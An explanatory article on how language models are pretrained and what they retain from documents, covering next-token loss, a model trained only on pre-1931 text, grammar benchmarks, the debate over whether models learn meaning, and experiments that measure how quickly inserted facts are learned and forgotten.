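# What language models learn from books and documents

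## How a language model is trained on text

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this type. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, mostly web pages but also books, scientific papers and computer code, adjusting it to improve its predictions of each next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this process pretraining in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, and say it gives models the knowledge that makes them good at language tasks.

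The procedure for training a language model on text is clearer than the kind of knowledge the model can gain from it. A person who has read a cookbook may be able to recite a line from it, answer a question about it, or cook from it, but having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. Language models can also have one kind of ability without another, and researchers have designed experiments to test them separately. Understanding those experiments requires some knowledge of how the models are trained.

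### Tokens and weights

Models work on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Chang and Bergen (2024), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens, "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. An algorithm sets the vocabulary beforehand by counting which pieces of text occur often, so a common word usually gets its own token while a rare one is split into several. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. He also says that, until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as numbered chunks instead of individual letters.

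Models split text into tokens differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under the other tokenizers in its comparison.

The weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. At the start of pretraining, the weights are random and the model's predictions are useless. By the end, the weights contain everything the model has kept from its training text. The model does not look things up in that text when it answers, so a developer could delete the text without changing the answers.

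### The training step

At each position in a passage, the model takes in the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with a four-word vocabulary, the text "So long and thanks for" yields scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". These become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

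Training then compares the probabilities with the token that stands next in the real text. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

Suppose the passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and treat "Canberra" as one token. After "The capital of Australia is", the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.20. The other 0.80 is spread across "Sydney", "a", "the" and the rest of the vocabulary. The loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The training program works backwards through the network and computes, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. With the new weights, the model gives "Canberra" a probability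 of 0.25, and the loss falls to −ln 0.25, or 1.39. (A single real update would usually move the probability much less.) Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the combined probability of the other tokens falls to 0.75.

The logarithm makes the penalty steep for tokens to which the model assigned a very low probability. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.06 lowers the loss by 1.79, whereas a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers it by only 0.05.

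Whatever the model predicted, its next prediction is based on the real text, so "Canberra" is now one of the given tokens and the model predicts what follows it. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. In practice, the program averages the loss over a large batch of positions before it changes the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. At that size, going through its 33 trillion training tokens would take about 350,000 updates.

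Even a finished model's average loss stays well above zero. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows the loss falling to roughly 1.7 by the end of a run over 7.1 trillion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.18 for the correct token. That is close to the starting point of the Canberra example. The loss stays this high because much of any text could continue in more than one way. Dozens of countries could follow "The capital of", for example, and the model could not learn from any amount of training which one the writer had in mind.

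The formula measures only how well the model predicts the actual next token. It has no term for truth. If a web page gives Australia's capital as Sydney, the loss on that page falls as the model assigns "Sydney" a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin explain that models produce false statements because this kind of training has no means of enforcing correctness. The formula also has no term for understanding the information or using it, for example to book a flight to the right city.

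Truth and understanding can still help a model predict text, and it learns them for that reason. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word takes some knowledge to fill in. Completing one requires knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and completing another requires knowing the square root of 4. A third begins "The professor said that", and if the next word is "he" often enough, the model learns in the same way to associate professors with men. Anything else a model learns in pretraining besides wording, it learns because that helped it predict the wording, or as a by-product of something that did. How much it learns this way is an empirical question.

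### The stages of training

The two DeepSeek-V4 models were pretrained on a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. That is about as long as 250 million novels, if a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens. In Chang and Bergen's survey, finished in 2023, the usual range went up to only 1.5 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* lists web pages, mathematics, code and long documents in the corpus, with particular emphasis on scientific papers and technical reports. Books are normally a small part of such a mixture. Barolo notes that web pages make up 85.3 per cent of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Developers filter the web text for quality, remove duplicates and avoid repeating documents where they can, so a model may be trained on an obscure page only once.

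Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to respond to users. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If the program draws at random from those probabilities, a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 will write it about one time in four, so whether the model knows the capital of Australia can be a matter of degree.

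A base language model continues a question as it would any other text. Jurafsky and Martin put "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it. They expect "Charles" and then "Darwin" as the most probable continuation, because text in that format normally goes on with an answer. Without the "A:", an answer is only one plausible continuation. The model may instead write another question, as in an exam paper, or an account of the asker's troubles, as in a forum post.

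Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that it responds to instructions. These texts are usually demonstrations, which show a behaviour instead of describing it, such as an instruction paired with a good response. A demonstration of summarising would include a news story and its summary rather than explain how to summarise one. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining.

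In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people who mark the better of two responses. DeepSeek used fixed rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and had the model itself grade the rest against a written rubric. Unlike in earlier stages, the training signal can depend on whether an answer is right or a program runs. Reinforcement learning also shapes the intermediate text, called thinking, that many current models write before their final answer.

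Actual pipelines are messier than this sequence. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single model to match them all. Many developers also follow pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses the same next-token loss on a smaller selection of text. The size of this stage varies widely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, whereas *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses the term for runs of about 100 to 200 million tokens, roughly ten times the size of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

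The size of the training set matters when interpreting experiments. A thousand copies of a document would be a tiny fraction of 32 trillion tokens, but they can make up most of a fine-tuning set. A model that learns the document well during fine-tuning may therefore learn very little of it from the same number of copies in the larger set.

### Text in the weights and text in the context

When a model answers, it also uses the text in its context, which consists of the user's question, any instructions from the developer, any attached documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this text does not change the model's weights. A model can still learn a new task from a few examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning, but the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay there.

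A model has word-for-word access to the text in its context, as in an open-book exam. Relying on text from training is more like a closed-book exam, because that text survives only through the small changes it made to the weights, alongside the changes from trillions of other tokens. Training covers far more text, however. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a context of one million tokens, or seven to eight novels, and its training corpus is about 32 million times as large.

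Training text also has an end date, the knowledge cutoff. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. A model can answer questions about events after its cutoff only if text about them enters the context, for instance from a web search. A correct answer from a product that searches the web is therefore weak evidence about what the model's weights contain, and a researcher testing the weights has to keep the document out of the context.

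The researcher also has to know whether the document was in the training text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the detailed composition of their corpora private, as Barolo points out, and a developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. Researchers can instead use one of the few models whose makers release the corpus, or write new documents about people and things that do not exist and train a model on those.

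### What "learning from a document" can mean

A model might train on a leaflet that reads, "The Marlow ferry leaves from the north pier. The fare is two pounds plus fifty pence for each stop." Saying that the model has learned from this leaflet could mean at least four things.

After training on a leaflet about the Marlow ferry, a model may have become better at predicting the leaflet's wording, which is all that the loss measures directly. Given "The Marlow ferry leaves from the", it puts a high probability on "north". At the extreme, it can reproduce the whole leaflet word for word, which is called verbatim memorisation. It may also have become better at predicting leaflets and writing about ferries in general, while retaining nothing specific to this leaflet.

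A language model may have encoded the facts in its training text, meaning that it can reproduce them when given wording close to the original. A tester might check this by having the model complete "The ferry to Marlow departs from the north", though this prompt already supplies most of the sentence.

A model recalls a fact if it can produce it in answer to a question, however the question is worded. This requires more than filling in the leaflet's missing words, because the question may not lead up to them as the leaflet did. For example, someone might ask where to wait with two children for the boat to Marlow, or which boat goes from the north pier.

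Finally, the model may be able to act on the leaflet. If it sells tickets, it charges £4.50 for a five-stop journey, although the leaflet contains no worked example of a fare. A model could recite the sentence about fares perfectly and still charge the wrong amount.

The gap between reciting the rule and charging the fare resembles the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Ryle drew it in a 1945 address and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He denied that knowing how is just a stock of rules, because applying a rule well itself takes know-how. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to language models, calling the two kinds declarative knowledge, such as the capital of France, and procedural knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle.

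The leaflet's fare rule is declarative knowledge when stated as a sentence, even though it describes a procedure. The model would show that it has procedural knowledge only by giving correct fares for new journeys.

Each of the nine cases below isolates one of these steps, from predicting wording to acting on what a text describes. In several, the researchers controlled what went into training, so that a success could have only one source. In others, they established that a model already had certain knowledge and then examined how it used that knowledge. The first case is a model trained only on text from before 1931. If the corpus is dated correctly, its training included nothing written since.

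## A model trained only on text from before 1931

Talkie is a language model with 13 billion weights, pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford list its sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

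Almost every other current model has learned from the web, either directly or through text written by a web-trained model. This makes it hard to tell which of its abilities come from language in general and which come from the web. A web-trained model may also have seen a test's questions and answers during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates scores. A model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have seen a test written in 2021.

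Talkie is small by current standards, with less than a hundredth as many weights and training tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. That model doesn't seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models trained only on historical text.

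To test whether the cutoff had worked, Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They used bits per byte, which is the total loss on a description, converted from nats to bits and divided by the text's length in bytes; higher values mean worse predictions. A 60-byte description with a total loss of 50 nats comes to 50 / (0.693 × 60), or 1.20 bits per byte. The values rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for historical models tested on events from Wikipedia timelines. A modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such rise, so the later events were not simply harder to predict.

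### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. Because the two models are the same size, equal computation means they trained on about the same number of tokens. Any large difference between their scores should therefore come from the text.

The two models performed similarly on tests of core language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but many of those questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. A model can't learn who first walked on the Moon from text written before 1931, so that half of the gap is weak evidence of how well talkie learned from its books.

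Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes partly from the subjects that old publications cover and partly from scanning errors. Every text in the corpus began on paper, so software had to convert images of the pages into characters. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" came out as "Emerald Cit4", and much of the surrounding passage is harder to read. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70 per cent. The twin's web text was digital from the start, so the comparison probably understates what a model could learn from clean copies of the same books.

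Leaked text could push talkie's scores the other way. A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or a 1960s edition of an old book may include a new introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The released model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff, to later volumes of journals that the catalogue had filed under the year of each journal's first issue.

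Talkie appears to contain little leaked knowledge. Luo and colleagues quizzed its chat version on 1,025 events from after 1930. It gave correct information on roughly nine of them (0.9 per cent), but never with the right year as well. It gave both correct information and the right year for 34.5 per cent of 719 earlier events. Leakage on this scale matters when testing whether talkie can forecast the future, but it can hardly explain the model's ability to use English or do arithmetic.

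The base model scored only 2.9 per cent on the earlier events. The fine-tuning texts included encyclopaedias, which may have added some history, but a rise that large probably came more from the model learning how to answer a question.

That later training brought in modern influence of another kind. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers built from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and similar works. They then used reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, judging the answers. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the smaller version of talkie also began to answer in listicles. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The way the chat version talks is therefore poor evidence of what a model learns from old books, though none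 of this affects the base model.

### A programming test

Python dates from 1991, six decades after talkie's cutoff. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the opening of a function and an English description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program checks the result against test cases. Levine and colleagues included randomly chosen Python functions in the context so the models could learn the notation from examples.

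Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed to succeed only once. This is a generous standard, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving the problem.

Even so, the historical models did far worse than models of the same architecture trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The historical models' scores improved slowly as the models grew. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to programs in the context.

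In the most interesting success, talkie was given a cipher function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decoded it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that talkie understands inverse functions. It may, since pre-1931 books contain plenty of arithmetic in which subtraction undoes addition. But talkie only needed to change one character of the function it was given, and it had 100 attempts. This success is therefore weak evidence that talkie could work out an inverse that differed more from the original function.

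### How prediction teaches grammar

A model can do well on language without modern text because knowing grammar helps it predict the next word in text from any period. In the sentence "The letters from the bishop were lost", a model that relied only on neighbouring words would favour "was" after "bishop", because "the bishop was" is a common sequence. If it gave "was" a probability of 0.15 and "were" 0.05, its loss on the actual next word, "were", would be −ln 0.05, or 3.00. A model that connected the verb with "letters" might reverse the two probabilities, which would reduce the loss to −ln 0.15, or 1.90.

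Nobody labels the subjects in the training text, but sentences with this structure recur throughout a large corpus with different nouns and verbs. Memorising one of them helps little with the next, whereas weights that track whether the subject is plural lower the loss on all of them, so gradient descent tends to find such weights. Subjects and verbs agreed in 1890 much as they do now, so a model can learn agreement as well from old newspapers as from web pages.

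Researchers test this kind of learning with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a word or so, only one of them acceptable. BLiMP, a benchmark that Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, includes this pair:

- Many girls insulted themselves.
- Many girls insulted herself.

The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each whole sentence. The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In this example, the result depends almost entirely on whether "themselves" is more probable than "herself" after "Many girls insulted". The model does not have to answer a question or know any grammatical terms, so the test works on base models. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) explains that BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering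 12 kinds of grammatical phenomena.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, uses BLiMP to test how much grammar a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the standard tracks. A child hears the smaller amount in the first two to five years of life and the larger in roughly the first twelve. The larger limit is about 130 million tokens, or one two-thousandth of talkie's corpus.

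Models trained on so little text still learn much of the grammar that BLiMP tests. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score in the challenge's new multilingual track by September 2026 was 80.75 per cent, from about 100 million words. The best scores on equivalent tests in Dutch and Chinese were 81.70 and 78.60 per cent, from about 50 million words each. The kind of text and the training method also matter. The best version of the dialogue-based entry described in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) scored 56.36 per cent, against 72.16 per cent for the organisers' baseline.

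Language models seem to need more weights to store knowledge than to learn grammar. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion weights on 10 to 100 million words. Scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, levelled off fairly early as the models grew. Scores on COMPS, which tests whether a model assigns plausible properties to things, continued to improve with size over much of the range, especially with 50 or 100 million words. A model with 124 million weights beat their 1.22-billion-weight model on BLiMP but scored lower on COMPS. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that COMPS depends more on memorised associations, which additional weights can store. A model can apply one agreement rule to thousands of nouns, but it must usually learn facts about different things separately.

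### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew a related distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which word forms exist and how they combine into sentences. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and understanding what other people think.

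Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues based the distinction partly on studies of the human brain. The areas that respond to sentences respond little to arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do sums or play chess. Since the two kinds of competence are separable in people, they argued that fluent text doesn't prove a model can reason, and that a model may have learned English even if it makes reasoning errors. They judged the models of the time to be close to human level in formal competence but uneven in functional competence.

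BLiMP mainly tests formal competence, and the Python problems test functional competence. Many benchmarks described as tests of language mix the two. In HellaSwag, for example, a model reads about an everyday scene and chooses the most sensible of four continuations, which takes some common sense as well as English. Luo and colleagues found that talkie's base model scored 49.8 per cent, close to the 48.8 per cent of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about an eighth as many weights. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion weights, scored 65.9 per cent.

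Some of Qwen's lead came from the style of the questions. Luo and colleagues selected scenes about activities that have changed little, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern Claude model rewrite them in 1800s prose. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 per cent on the selected scenes to 54.0 on the rewritten ones. Talkie's score hardly changed, from 51.2 to 52.3, so the gap between the models shrank from 15 points to less than 2. An unfamiliar style can make a model's common sense look worse than it is, whether the model is modern or old. Talkie has three times as many weights as Qwen3-4B, so the near tie does not show that old text teaches common sense as efficiently as web text.

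### The octopus and the argument about meaning

Whether talkie understands the scenes in such a test is a separate question. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as anything observable in the language itself, such as marks on a page or characters in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. What a speaker intends to communicate is about something outside language. A corpus contains only the expressions, so, they argued, a model has nothing from which to learn how those expressions relate to what they are about.

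They illustrated the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one person will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts sending its own replies. It can manage small talk, and when one islander describes building a coconut catapult, it can get by with a reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what the words refer to.

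Bender and Koller concluded only that machines cannot learn meaning from training on form alone. They allowed that other signals, such as images paired with text, might supply what is missing.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models can infer some of what writers were thinking, even though the training text gives no direct evidence of it. Writers' beliefs and goals affect which words come next, so a model that infers them will predict better. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what the models write, much as a person's intentions influence what that person says.

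Andreas showed how this could happen with a toy encyclopedia. One group of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, another group believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. He then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal state halfway through an article, and it correctly identified the author's group in 98 per cent of new articles. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first group, 89 per cent of the articles it generated matched that group's beliefs.

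His evidence from real text included a 2017 experiment led by Alec Radford, later one of talkie's makers. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose value indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, although the network's training data included no star ratings. Setting the unit high or low made the network write positive or negative reviews.

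These results are good evidence against the idea that text carries no usable information about its writers' intentions, but weaker evidence against the rest of Bender and Koller's argument. Andreas's network learned which statements go together in one author's work, but it had no contact with the animals that some of the statements described. Andreas said that the models represent agents only in a narrow sense, and that his network as a whole had no coherent beliefs about its toy world. Someone who thinks meaning requires a connection to things outside the text can accept both claims and still agree with Bender and Koller.

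Talkie's language scores do not count against the octopus argument, because the octopus is already excellent at form. The Python test is more relevant because, like the bear attack, it involved a request for which the training text had provided little preparation, and talkie mostly failed. The web-trained models also learned from text alone, but they did much better because their training text included far more about programming. Similarly, an octopus that had overheard a thousand conversations about fighting bears might send useful advice. Failure in a new situation can therefore reflect a gap in the training text, so it does not by itself show that a model lacks meaning. Bender and Koller could reply that the better-informed octopus still would not know what a bear is, and no score in the talkie experiments could settle that.

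A proper test of Andreas's claims would look inside talkie for representations of its writers, but Levine and colleagues' comparisons use only its outputs. Those outputs give mixed hints. If talkie could infer a writer's period well, it should be able to imitate different decades. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found it only modestly good at this. Talkie's nineteenth-century passages tended to sound too modern, perhaps because more of its training text came from later years.

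A conversation in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* fits Andreas's account better. Asked whether there would be a second world war, talkie said there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of lingering hatreds in Europe. Some details of the Second World War had leaked into its training. On Andreas's account, the model need not hold a single belief about the war, and the question may have led it to continue as a writer of 1930 would. The leaked details may also have been too faint to affect the answer. Levine and colleagues did not choose which facts leaked or how often they appeared, so researchers cannot use talkie to learn how many times a model must read something before it retains it. They can control both by writing the passages themselves and inserting them during training.

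## Invented passages inserted into a training run

OLMo is a family of language models whose makers publish the training text, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anyone with enough computing power can restart training from a checkpoint and change the text that comes next. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*

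Researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write 120 encyclopaedia-style passages about things that do not exist, and inserted them into OLMo's normal training text. Forty passages were each inserted ten times, word for word, at intervals of 100 training steps. Another forty followed the same schedule but were paraphrased differently each time, and the last forty were inserted only once. After the first 1,000 steps, training continued for 1,500 more on ordinary text alone. Each step used a batch of about 4.2 million tokens, so the passages were a small part of the text, as a new fact is in real pretraining.

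### One passage and its tests

One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars. Its prime minister is Zorgon, and his deputy is Calidus. The passage mentions Zorgon's political reforms and a diplomatic initiative with the moon Deimos. According to a separate sentence, the initiative was meant to establish ties between planets.

Chang and colleagues wrote 15 test sentences, or probes, for each passage. The last few words of a probe are its target, and the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the target after the rest of the sentence. Five probes copy a sentence from the passage, five paraphrase those sentences, and five require the model to combine several sentences. The Martian passage has these among its probes, with the targets in bold:

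- Exact sentence: "Mars … underwent significant political reform under **Zorgon's leadership**"
- Paraphrase: "Mars … experienced substantial political transformation during **Zorgon's leadership**"
- Combination: a sentence about the initiative to establish interplanetary ties, ending "with one of Mars' moons, namely **Deimos**"

A model that had never trained on the passage might guess "Deimos", since Mars has only two moons. Chang and colleagues therefore looked at how much the probability changed, rather than how high it was. Even the paraphrased probes supply most of the sentence, so they test whether a model has encoded a fact more than whether it can recall it.

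Both of their measures use ℓ, the natural logarithm of the target's probability, which is the loss on the target with its sign reversed. The first measure, called effectivity, is the gain from one encounter with a passage:

gain = ℓ(peak after the encounter) − ℓ(just before the encounter)

The peak comes a few steps after the model sees the passage because the training program blends each weight change with earlier ones. Chang and colleagues therefore used the highest value within 50 steps as the peak.

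The second measure, called retainability, is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the peak that follows the last encounter:

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first encounter)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first encounter)]

Suppose ℓ is −10 before the first encounter, −6 at the last peak, and −8 some time later. R is then 2/4, or 0.5. The target's probability has risen from 0.005 per cent to 0.25 per cent and then fallen to 0.03 per cent, so a model can keep half its gain in ℓ and still be very unlikely to produce the target.

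### Gains that fade

The probability of the targets jumped each time a passage appeared, then fell until the next appearance. The jumps were largest for exact sentences and smallest for combinations. For a fact that appeared ten times, the probability rose in a sawtooth pattern, with each gain adding to what remained of the earlier ones.

Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe, but those gains tended to fade faster. By 2,000 steps into the experiment, the two groups were at similar levels. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training text produces better models.

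The first encounter with a passage gave the largest gain, and later encounters gave smaller, roughly equal gains. Part of the first gain may have come from the model learning what the passages were generally like instead of the particular facts in them, since GPT-4 wrote all of Chang and colleagues' passages to one template. *FictionalQA* (2025), which tested models on documents about invented events, warns that this may happen with such documents.

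The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion-weight model. More pretraining had no such effect, as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one trained on about 170 billion. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, as training goes on, but this does not fully explain the result. When Chang and colleagues used the same learning rate at every checkpoint, the later ones still showed no advantage. They suggest that more text improves a model's knowledge mainly by repeating more facts often enough for the model to learn them, rather than by making the model learn faster.

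When they plotted R against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points lay close to a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The constant a is the share of the original gain that disappears each time the number of steps grows tenfold, so the model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For exact sentences, the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens had an a of 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although R itself falls logarithmically. R is computed from log probabilities, so the probability falls roughly as a power of the number of steps.

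This fading is easy to miss in a finished model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that placed single copies of documents at different points in an OLMo 2 run. Measurements during the run showed that most of the copies' effect faded. At the end of the run, though, early copies had about as much effect as late ones, which looked like no fading over 45 billion tokens. The effect of the early copies had longer to fade, but the learning rate was high when they arrived, and these two influences cancelled out.

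### How often a fact has to recur

If the straight line continues, R eventually reaches zero, and the model is back where it was before it met the passage. Chang and colleagues estimated where this would happen. For paraphrased probes after paraphrased passages, the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens had an a of 0.23 and would reach zero after 10^10.94 tokens, or about 87 billion. Measured in tokens since the last peak, the line is:

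R(T) = 0.23 × log₁₀(87 billion / T)

After 1 billion tokens, 45 per cent of the gain remains. After 10 billion, 22 per cent remains, and after 87 billion, none does. Chang and colleagues call this last interval the learnability threshold. If a fact recurs less often than that, the model loses all of the gain from each mention before the next one, however long training lasts. In a run of three trillion tokens, the size of the Dolma corpus, a fact would need about 34 evenly spaced mentions to stay within the threshold.

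The effect of different intervals is clearer with some invented numbers. Suppose that each mention adds 0.5 to ℓ, that every gain fades along this line independently of the others, and that the answer starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent. After a long period of training, just before the next mention, the model would be in this position:

| Tokens between mentions | Earlier gains still present, added together | Probability of the answer |
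|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.67 of one gain | 0.14% |
| 1 billion | 8.4 gains | 6.6% |

Under these assumptions, the model barely learns a fact that recurs every 10 billion tokens, even though that interval is well inside the threshold. The total gain levels off after eight or nine mentions, because the oldest gains are then disappearing as fast as new ones arrive. A fact must recur within the threshold to be learned, but it may need to recur far more often before the model is likely to give the answer.

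The figure of 87 billion is an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, at which point R on the line is about a quarter. If the decline levels off after that, rare facts could accumulate slowly and there would be no sharp threshold. Chang and colleagues also point out that the threshold would differ between facts, because related facts elsewhere in the corpus may support one and contradict another.

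The threshold also depends on the model and the batch size. For the same kind of probe, the 1-billion-weight model's threshold was about 22 billion tokens. When Chang and colleagues cut the larger model's batch size to a sixteenth, its threshold fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. Most of that drop came from having fewer tokens in each step. Counted in steps, the threshold roughly halved, from about 21,000 to 9,400. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches are more than 20 times the size of OLMo's, so its threshold in tokens could be much higher, but two batch sizes are too few to estimate by how much.

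Chang and colleagues also never asked the models to write an answer, so they could not tell how high a fact's probability had to be before a model could answer with it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) investigated this with four of their passages. Preliminary tests showed what probability corresponded to correct answers. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusted the number of paraphrases in the training text during the pretraining of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model to reach that probability, and the finished model had learned the facts.

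*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Models that had never trained on the facts scored around chance. Accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of exposures, so each further gain took many more exposures.

### Why models know rare facts poorly

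Researchers had noticed that the frequency of a fact in the training text mattered before anyone explained why. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the text the models had trained on. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

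The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, so they looked at how well people did on a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents. This only partly rules out that explanation, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, and pages on obscure subjects are shorter.

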